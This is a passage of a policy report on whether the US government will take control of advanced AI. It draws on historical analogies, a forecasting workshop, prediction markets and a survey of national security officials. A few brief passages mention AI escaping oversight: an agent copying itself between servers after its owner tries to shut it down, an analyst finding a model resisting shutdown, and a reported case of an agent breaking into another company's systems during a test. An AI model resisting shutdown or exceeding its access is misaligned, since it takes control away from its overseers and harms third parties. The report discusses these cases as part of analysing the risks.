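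The people involved disagree about what forced the retreat. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin asked 55 of them for interviews about the plan to hold keys, and just over a fifth agreed. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive factor was the industry's argument that foreigners wouldn't buy products that Washington could unlock. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the court rulings the main cause. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, recalled that briefings for the president never mentioned those cases. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, thought nobody had examined the industry's argument very closely, and that the NSA was in no position to rebut it because "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

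Jim Bidzos, who ran an encryption company, remembered Bill Clinton telling him in 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. Bidzos is not a neutral witness, but if he remembered correctly, the president understood the issue well and was still undecided.

Public mathematics and commercial demand together probably defeated the policy. Because the mathematics of encryption was public, foreign companies could supply what American companies couldn't. An industry count in 1993 found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. But the NSA might have tolerated public knowledge alone, since PGP was too hard for most people to use and, according to Baker, the agency expected amateur programs to contain mistakes it could exploit. Online commerce then made good encryption necessary for ordinary business, which gave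 some of the country's richest companies a reason to fight the rules. The government also wanted to buy cheap commercial software with decent security.

Diffie and Landau judge that the cryptography export policy, usually remembered as a failure, worked for forty of its fifty years. It worked while governments were nearly the only customers. An AI model that anyone can download is in much the same position as PGP. But training a frontier model takes scarce chips and huge data centres, whereas Zimmermann could write PGP on his own. The history of cryptography is therefore a better guide to what happens after a model's release than to whether a state could take control of the lab that trained it.

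### Biologists who wrote their own rules

In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

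Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none of them. The Asilomar meeting probably helped, since the scientists could point to a system that already worked. But they also lobbied hard, and new evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than they had feared, so it's hard to say how much the meeting itself achieved. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could also lose its federal grants, so this wasn't purely self-regulation. That threat would be much weaker against AI labs funded by investors.

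The organisers of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons off the agenda. By then the Soviet government, although it had signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972, was starting a large secret programme to make them with the new genetics. American officials had access to the same published research as Soviet officials, but mostly left recombinant DNA to scientists and their funders.

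### A president watches a film

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend. According to *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

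Experts had been giving the same warning for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, explained in 1967 how hard it would be to keep secrets on a computer that people could reach from outside, and he later advised the film's writers. The warning got a president's attention only sixteen years later, when Reagan saw the film. This fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders put great weight on vivid impressions, although here the impression only led Reagan to ask a question, which his military staff answered.

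The directive gave the NSA's director the job of approving security standards for government computers, including systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. This overlapped with the responsibilities of civilian agencies. An NSA plan to stop endorsing products that used the Data Encryption Standard also worried banks and other businesses. According to the National Research Council, Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the unclassified work to an agency of the Commerce Department. The film had helped produce the presidential directive, but the NSA kept its new authority over civilian systems for only about three years.

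### Choosing cases by their likeness to AGI

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to choose historical cases more systematically. It asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled earlier problems, and together they listed six features of AGI that a useful comparison should share. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* rates the 2008 financial crisis as the closest match among the cases it examined in any detail.

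| Feature expected of AGI | How far the 2008 crisis shared it |
|---|---|
| It becomes a threat at a hard-to-predict time | Largely, though financial crises happen fairly regularly |
| The world has little experience of it | Partly, since the crisis was new in scale more than in kind |
| A good outcome needs difficult global coordination | Partly, since the coordination needed was mostly national |
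| Preparation takes a lot of careful work in advance | Sinick's study didn't go deep enough to say |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Partly, since reputations were at stake but very few lives |
| Failure is a global disaster and success a global benefit | On a smaller scale, though closer than the other cases |

Sinick called the decisions that led to the 2008 financial crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with the risks of AI. Recessions hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet these people failed to foresee the crisis and prevent it. Senior officials had dismissed warnings from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each official could assume that they were somebody else's job. That seems a real danger with AI too, because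 it affects almost every department.

Sinick judged climate change a poor comparison because its harm would fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers less personal incentive to act, and because its expected damage was far smaller than AI's. The second reason depends on MIRI's view of how dangerous AI is. A minister who thinks AI's danger is uncertain and a long way off might find climate change quite a good comparison.

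Solar storms that damage power grids seemed too minor to be a useful comparison. Even the highest damage estimate, $30 billion a year, adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with roughly $13 trillion in American losses from the 2008 crisis. Smallpox was only somewhat similar to AI, because the disease had existed for millennia before the campaign to eradicate it. Sinick looked briefly at the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where governments may have acted surprisingly fast, and at the Cuban missile crisis, where leaders seem to have made many poor decisions. Recombinant DNA was on a list of cases to study later.

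MIRI described the work on the financial crisis as shallow. It rested on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions from the project as a whole. The six features also concern only how well officials handle a danger, not whether a technology would give one country power over another or whether a state could take it from its owners. The financial crisis may be a reasonable guide to whether officials would miss the risks of AI, but it has little to do with whether they would want AI for themselves.

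### Does the state always end up in charge?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), published in March, makes a much bolder claim about history. Grogan writes that every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that materially changes state power "has been brought under government authority in national security applications". Grogan treats nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography as precedents, and argues that AI will follow, whatever AI developers want.

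The claim covers only "national security applications", so it is much weaker than it sounds. A state nearly always decides how its own soldiers and spies use a technology, whether the technology is lorries or missiles. Grogan accepts that this authority need not include ownership of the underlying science. The claim may well be true in this sense, but it would still be true if private companies built the most powerful AI and sold it to whomever they liked.

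If government authority instead means the power to decide who else gets the technology, cryptography is a counterexample, although Grogan counts it as support. He cites "mandatory key escrow demands" that came before the technology spread "beyond regulatory reach". But the Clipper chip's key escrow standard was voluntary, and the state no longer controls a technology that has spread beyond regulators' reach.

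The US government did keep some of its authority over encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* describes a policy under which officials still reviewed products before sale and could use licences to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. A 1994 law had also let the government require telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. The government had given up control of most of the ordinary market but kept the powers that mattered most to its intelligence agencies. It could end up with similarly limited powers over AI, which would fall far short of nationalization.

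The history of recombinant DNA shows another weakness in Grogan's rule. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union was secretly building them. Both governments had authority over the military use of genetics, so the rule fits both, even though their policies were opposite. It therefore doesn't help predict what a government will do with AI.

The claim is also hard to test because Grogan doesn't define a material change in state power. If a technology stayed in private hands, a defender of the rule could reply that it had never mattered enough. A fair test would require defining the term first and then applying that definition to a longer list than these five famous examples, such as the 35 technologies other researchers have compiled.

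Grogan's own recommendation shows that "authority" can involve little control. He argues that governments should favour AI models whose weights anyone can download, since no company can then withdraw the model or change its terms. A defence ministry that runs such a model on its own computers becomes independent of the supplier but gains no power over a rival ministry that has downloaded the same file.

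## Base rates and structured forecasts of a government-led AI project

Grogan's rule is based on five famous technologies. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney compiled a list of 35 technologies, all developed in the United States, for a forecasting workshop they ran in 2025 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In the main result, reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the eleven participants gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build the first AI system to reach AIR-10, the threshold at which AI makes leading research teams ten times faster.

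Participants had to assume that somebody in the United States develops AIR-10 first, by the end of 2035. The question used Anderson-Samways and Delaney's strict test, which requires the government to have both authority over training and possession of the finished model. Buying AIR-10 after a company has finished it doesn't count, nor does building only a later and more powerful system. But the government doesn't have to choose the training data or hold the only copy.

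### How the workshop worked

Anderson-Samways and Delaney began with 82 names and invited 26 people, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, compare their reasons and forecast again, but it doesn't ask them to reach a consensus. The session took three hours online:

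1. Participants practised expressing their uncertainty as a range and asked about unclear definitions.
2. Each privately entered a forecast, a 90% range and reasons.
3. They saw one another's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, then the data on the 35 innovations, and could revise their numbers.
4. They discussed their disagreements with a facilitator from the RAND Corporation.
5. They entered final forecasts, which the organisers averaged.

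To give a 90% range around a probability, participants had to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, then choose a range that they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's answer. The average range for the main question was 11% to 61%, so participants thought that better information could make a government-led project look either unlikely or more likely than not.

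### Five base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to suggest how likely an outcome is. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used five reference classes and worked out how often a project in each would have passed their test.

| Reference class | Government-led | Why AIR-10 might belong in it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | Training it may be enormously expensive |
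| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is hard to build, and the payoff is uncertain |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | Companies and armed forces will both want it |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It will affect many industries and could be very profitable |
| Historically significant American AI models | 23% | Private companies may keep leading a field they already lead |

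AIR-10 plausibly belongs in all five classes, so the history doesn't supply a single base rate. Even if two people agreed about every case on the list, one who thinks of AIR-10 mainly as the next AI model would start at 23%, while one who thinks of it mainly as a gigantic construction project would start at 78%.

The base rate from past megaprojects may be too high for AI. Governments led most megaprojects partly because nobody else could afford them, but private companies are already paying for frontier AI, and one participant doubted that Washington would spend enough to compete with them. The 23% figure may be too low, because earlier AI models gave a president little reason to want control. A system that could do ten years of research in one year would give a president more reason to want it.

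The simple average of the five rates is 52%. The organisers also gave participants a statistical tool that estimated how much each feature, such as high cost or dual use, changed the chance of government leadership. If the user treated all five classes as equally informative, the tool gave AIR-10 a 59% chance of coming from a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The interval is wide because the data cover only 35 innovations. If none appears twice, each class has about seven, so reclassifying one innovation could change a class's rate by 14 points.

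Some of the classifications are debatable because they depend on which stage of a technology's development counts. The airplane looks private if the Wright brothers' invention is what counts, but during the Second World War companies such as Boeing and Lockheed were building aircraft for the US government. An overlapping list of about 27 innovations since the 1880s uses a looser definition of control, making at least half of the important decisions, and gives a base rate of only 28%. The government controlled 35% of the innovations on that list made during wars or the Cold War and 19% of those made in peacetime. It also controlled 38% of the billion-dollar projects and 24% of the cheaper ones. These comparisons depend on fewer than eight government-controlled innovations, so they are suggestive at best.

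### What the participants expected

The forecasters gave an average of 28% and the policy experts 40%. They also divided their probability among five forms that a government-led project might take.

| Form | Chance | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private |
| Private contractor | 9% | One private lab willingly signs a contract and does all the work |
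| Government lab | 4% | One government lab does all the work |
| Nationalization | 4% | A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government uses the law to force one private lab to build the system |

Participants favored a consortium partly because it would spare officials from picking one winning company. One added that a consortium might need coordination rather than a large appropriation from Congress. The definition of a consortium was also broad, covering any project with at least two labs. Government labs scored low because they are far behind the leading companies in computing power and especially talent.

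The 4% chance of nationalization covers only a government takeover of an AI company during the final training run. A lab the government bought before the run began would count as a government lab, and a seizure after the run finished wouldn't count at all. Two participants thought a seizure after the run was more likely than a takeover in mid-project, because officials would by then have seen impressive results. None of the 35 past innovations involved nationalization as the workshop defined it.

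The 3% for compulsion similarly covers only a narrow set of cases. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against the company. A lab that signed a contract to build AIR-10 because of such a threat would probably count as a willing contractor, since the workshop put pressure short of legal force in that category.

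Three participants cited national security as a reason to expect a government-led project, particularly if China seemed close to matching American AI. But four thought Washington would rather support private companies than replace them, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Another objection was that officials might not notice AIR-10 at all, since a system that speeds up research is less alarming than one that helps design a biological weapon. One participant expected labs to pass AIR-10 "without any government attention". The forecast therefore depends partly on whether officials would notice and weigh the technology in time, as well as on whether they would want to control it.

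Participants also estimated who would run a government-led project. They gave a 46% chance to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency and 54% to a civilian body such as the Energy Department. Multiplying the 34% chance of a government-led project by 46% gives about a 16% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the first project to reach AIR-10. The same calculation gives 21% with the experts' averages (40% and 53%) and 11% with the forecasters' (28% and 40%).

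Across the five reference classes, military or intelligence agencies controlled an average of 77% of the government-led projects, which suggests a larger military role. The organisers hadn't calculated this figure by the time of the workshop, so participants never saw it. Some argued that a project started for national security would naturally go to a national security agency. Others pointed to the Energy Department's supercomputers, or to the foreign researchers at leading labs whom a military project might have to exclude.

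### How much weight the 34% can bear

Eleven people is a small group, although in studies of the method, groups larger than about twelve were little more accurate. If one of the five experts had answered 90% rather than 30%, the experts' average would have risen by 12 points, the size of the gap between the experts and the forecasters. More than half the people invited didn't take part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the idea of a government project.

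Skilled forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the next year, which gives some reason to prefer the forecasters' lower number. But there is much less evidence about how well they do over a decade. The main study of long-range forecasts covered political variables that change slowly, while AI policy in 2026 is changing quickly.

The 34% forecast assumes that AIR-10 arrives first in the United States by 2035. Someone who gives that a 50% chance should multiply it by 34%, which leaves a 17% chance of a government-led American project reaching AIR-10 by then. The condition also excludes later dates, when the government would have had more time to hire researchers and build computing centres, so a participant could reasonably give a higher number for 2045 than for 2030.

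Participants' forecasts changed little on average after discussion, and their first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones (an R² of 0.9). Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, most often mentioning megaprojects. They still ended far below the tool's 59%, which suggests that they thought today's government or AI industry differs from past governments or industries. The average width of participants' 90% ranges barely changed, from 49 to 50 points. The two most sceptical participants became less certain, finishing with ranges of 0–35% and 1–40%.

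### Why the forecasting sites disagree

When Anderson-Samways and Delaney wrote, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". The figure appears to come from the Metaculus question *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), on which forecasters by July 2025 gave governments 15% and for-profit groups 76%.

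Much of the gap between 13% and 34% may come from the wording rather than from different expectations about the future. Metaculus asked what type of group would do the research, and a company working under a government contract is still a for-profit group. In the workshop, the contractor, consortium and compulsion scenarios made up 26 of the 34 points, and private labs could do the work in all three. Only 8 points went to projects that a government lab would finish by itself.

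Forecasts of nationalization are much higher when the question defines it loosely. In June 2025, Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave a 78% chance of "soft" nationalization of at least one frontier company by 2030 and 47% for "hard" nationalization. The hard version required majority ownership or comprehensive control. The soft version required meeting only one condition in each of two out of three categories. Two voting board seats for government appointees plus unusually strict federal cybersecurity rules would qualify, even if the company still decided what to train and when to release it. A Metaculus version, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), gave 75% for soft nationalization, but had only three forecasters.

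These prices can also reflect what traders have been reading. The probability on Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an argument about what the government would do, although the government had done nothing new.

### What changed by late 2026

The most comparable Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), gave a 10% chance early in 2025 that the group would be part of a government project, and 11% in October 2026. But only three more people had entered a forecast since October 2025, so the forecast may have been stable partly because few people were paying attention.

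Forecasts of the government taking control of *some* AI company were higher, since the company wouldn't have to be the first to build anything. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stayed at 20% for the period before 2029 as the number of forecasters grew from 82 to 139. On 18 March, traders betting real money on Kalshi gave a 37% chance of the government taking operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). Later that spring, Octagon AI (2026) listed it at 40%. The price had fallen nine points on one day in April and regained them two days later for no apparent reason. People had traded only 419 contracts, each worth a dollar at most, so a single trader with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price.

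Other 2026 forecasts concerned weaker forms of state control. In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 20% chance that the federal government would own any stake in Anthropic by January 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the same month, in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, that Trump was open to partial public ownership of AI firms. A minority stake wouldn't meet the workshop's test unless it came with authority over training and possession of the model. The role that The Cairo Review described for Washington that summer, as an evaluator and early user of frontier models but not their owner or operator, wouldn't meet it either.

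The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and skilled forecasters when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Both groups gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This was very close to what the question described, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

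The expected date of AGI changed the most. Between June and October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the same site, moved slightly the other way, with its median slipping from November 2027 to February 2028 over the year to October 2026. If both October medians were right, a government crash programme would have less than three years to produce AGI before somebody else did. The Manhattan Project took slightly longer than that from Roosevelt's approval of the plants to a tested bomb, and it had no private competitor. A government that started in 2028 would probably have to build on the companies' work, which may be why the workshop's participants thought a consortium the most likely form.

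## Surveys of what officials believe about AI

The participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop had to guess how officials would judge a system like AIR-10. Asking officials would be simpler, but most large surveys about advanced AI have been of AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, instead surveyed people who work in national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 of them, who answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

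Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department, and about a third in the president's offices, such as the National Security Council staff.

### When they expect AGI, and whether they expect to control it

IST asked about "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such systems would emerge. The median best guess was 2032, soon enough that the next president would have to deal with AGI, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. For AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains, the median was 2038, though twenty respondents said such AI would never emerge.

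Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. IST kept their best guesses and dropped their other years. This is a reason to treat the survey's percentages as rough. Experiments that score officials' estimates against known answers are a better test of how well officials handle probabilities.

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends. The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its publicity. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) states that 33% of respondents expected the scenario, which confuses a median probability with a share of people. The typical respondent thought the scenario probably wouldn't happen, but Mauro (2026),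 in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the survey's lead author as telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would.

It's also unclear what respondents took "outside human control" to mean. Many apparently had something milder than mass death in mind, since they were much less worried about catastrophes on that scale. Only 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. An AI agent that keeps copying itself between rented servers after its owner tries to shut it down, for example, would be outside human control but might not kill anyone.

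Respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and only 5% were very confident that they would. Many of the people who would have to recognise a frightening demonstration of AI therefore don't count on getting one, though forecasts like Aschenbrenner's rely on such demonstrations to persuade Washington to act.

### Risk above their own limit

IST's most quoted finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. IST asked respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Respondents chose a range for each question, such as "1% to under 5%", and IST compared the two ranges.

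Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower one. The 61% is the first two groups combined, about 34 people, which is less than a third of everyone who took the survey. Somebody who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might think the risk is 1.5% and set their limit at 4%, so people in the second group may not think the risk exceeds their limit. That leaves about 25 people who clearly thought the risk was above their limit and about 22 who clearly thought it was below.

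The evidence doesn't support the claim that most national security experts find the risk unacceptable. Of the respondents, 24% were too uncertain to name any limit, and those who did name one differed too widely to give an administration a usable answer about how much risk to run. The largest group, 35%, would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, while 12% would accept 20% or more.

Respondents agreed more about how badly prepared the government is. When IST asked where defences against AI threats were weakest, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Some respondents wrote that no process exists for deciding how to respond to a sign of lost control. If an intelligence analyst concluded that a model was resisting shutdown, no rule would determine who would intervene or how serious the situation had to be first. An alert system like the one Hastings-Woodhouse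 proposes would get the analyst's message to the White House faster, but the people receiving it would still have to improvise a response.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the lack of a process among their areas of consensus, although they say that a fairly small group wrote about loss of control. The comments are better read as testimony from insiders than as a measure of opinion. But insiders are well placed to know whether a process exists, and they have little obvious reason to say there is none if there is one.

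### What they say about their colleagues

Respondents bluntly criticized the rest of the government. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another thought that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". They complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government cannot independently check what companies tell it. Some worried that firms could use the government's dependence on them for information to shape policy for profit.

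These complaints suggest that officials may overrate AI in some ways and underrate it in others. Officials who rely on information from companies that sell AI might overrate it. One respondent thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future but underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Another objected that officials treat AI as a tool to buy when it is changing the conditions in which states deter and fight one another. Allison's account of agencies and their routines would predict roughly this tendency to treat AI as another purchase.

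People often think they understand more than their colleagues, so we shouldn't take these descriptions entirely at face value. Still, they suggest the 111 respondents aren't typical of the officials around them. The median respondent expects AGI by 2032, and many respondents believe their institutions are planning as if it were much further off.

A minority rejected the idea of AGI altogether. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Another argued that AI can strengthen national security whatever one believes about AGI, and several suspected companies of bending the definition to attract investment. Officials can hold these views and still understand the technology. A general could rank AI above every other military programme because of its value for cyber defence, and still think that asking when AGI will arrive is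 a waste of time. Measuring officials' understanding by when they expect AGI would wrongly class that general as a sceptic.

IST learned much more about respondents' views of the military stakes than of the economic ones. Respondents saw the greatest benefits in cybersecurity (78%) and intelligence analysis (73%), and 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Economic stakes came up mainly when IST asked about AI's promise for humanity, and just over a quarter of respondents mentioned material abundance or relief from work.

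The survey has little on whether the state should take control. Most respondents believed in AGI, but they showed no wish for the crash government programme that Aschenbrenner expects. Several preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project", which they thought would make the government more dependent on a few firms. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is presumably what a national AGI project would build. Asked to choose between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

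### Who the 111 represent

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 to everyone who finished the survey. About a third of those invited finished. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, so people who didn't take the subject seriously had good reason not to start or finish it. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI important.

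In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, write that the sample's size was meant to keep it from leaning too far either way. But a larger sample only reduces random error. A thousand people found through the same networks would probably have had the same leanings.

The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. That support may have affected which questions IST asked, and it helps explain why the press release led with the 61%. It doesn't show that anyone influenced the answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which has no comparable campaign, helped design the questions.

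Few of the respondents could have committed the government to anything. The highest-ranking people IST describes are former under secretaries, former assistant secretaries and retired generals. According to a survey team member quoted by Mauro, many other respondents were still serving, which is valuable because forecasting researchers had found such people very hard to reach. These serving respondents are more likely to draft options for a president than to choose among them.

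The survey's dates also affect how to read its results. IST began collecting answers shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, when AI was being widely discussed in the respondents' field. It stopped just before OpenAI disclosed one of the year's clearest examples of an AI system exceeding its limits, in which one of the company's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

Other recent surveys are larger but provide less evidence of how important officials think AI is. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier (Hawkins 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). Officials who use a chatbot to prepare for a hearing may regard AI as just a better search engine.

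Surveys of foreign policy experts reach people who advise governments or used to work in them. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal found that the experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is ready to govern the AI that may be coming. This supports IST's finding about preparedness, although the two organisations probably draw on overlapping groups of experts. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, 447 strategists and foresight specialists pointed to AI that equals or surpasses human abilities as one of the developments of the next ten years.

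### Older surveys of elected officials

Earlier surveys had more representative samples, but of local officials. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, used a representative sample of 690 local US officials to study how regulators might approach technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Another team surveyed local elected officials about AI's future impact and regulation, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds, so they span the months when AI became a major public issue.

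These surveys are out of date, since even the most recent took place three years before IST's. They also cover officials with different powers. A city council can decide whether its police buy facial recognition, but it has no say over a frontier lab's next training run or over what the Pentagon tells the president about China. We can't infer a defence secretary's view of AGI from local officials' views on technologies such as driverless taxis.

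Members of a national parliament are closer to the relevant decisions. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), for which YouGov did the polling, found that 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. At least some of the optimists, then, didn't feel they understood its effects. The 23% figure measures confidence rather than knowledge, and an MP who admitted in June 2023 to not understanding AI may have been better informed than one who claimed to.

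### How far officials are from AI researchers

IST's respondents had considerably higher expectations about the arrival of AGI than researchers did. By contrast, people who fear that governments will be slow usually assume that officials expect less from AI than researchers do.

The best recent comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their April and May forecasts of when AGI will arrive, made as IST was starting its own survey. The largest survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is older. It was conducted in October 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI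 venues.

| Who answered | What they were dating | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IST's national security practitioners, 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
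| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |

The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. LEAP also counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of its panellists agree that it has, and they might not agree until some time after the technology exists.

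Part of the gap comes from these definitions. IST's definition has no cost limit and doesn't mention physical work, whereas the researchers in 2023 were forecasting when machines could also do physical work, such as wiring a house. But definitions can't easily explain the whole gap, because IST's respondents expected even superintelligence in 2038, twelve years before LEAP's experts expected AGI.

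Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. The last two rows of the table describe nearly the same achievement, yet the answers are almost seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers' answers implied earlier dates when they were asked for the year by which AI would have a given probability of reaching a milestone than when they were asked for the probability that it would do so by a given year. The middle forecast for machines that do every task was 17 years away, or about 2040, with the first form and 34 years away with the second. IST used the first form. Comparing only answers to that form narrows the gap between IST's respondents and the 2023 researchers from fifteen years to about eight, and the researchers were answering more than two years earlier.

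Of the 277 LEAP experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 were research staff at policy think tanks and 63 were computer scientists. The difference between IST's respondents and LEAP's may therefore be partly a difference between two groups of policy specialists.

None of this establishes who is right, but an early result on one of LEAP's questions suggests that the experts' later dates for AGI deserve no automatic preference. LEAP asked its experts how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, so most of the progress the experts expected by December had already happened. This is only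 indirect evidence about AGI, because the test covers only software tasks.

The practitioners' date also fell between the June and October Metaculus medians for the first general AI system. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of experts has shortened its estimates in recent years, and no group's forecasts look especially reliable.

The practitioners don't seem more alarmed about catastrophe than the experts. In its LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 5% if AI advances rapidly by 2030 and 1% if it advances slowly. Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, about eighty times as many as the one in IST's question. Yet most of IST's respondents put the chance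 of the smaller catastrophe below 5%.

### The complaint that officials believe too much

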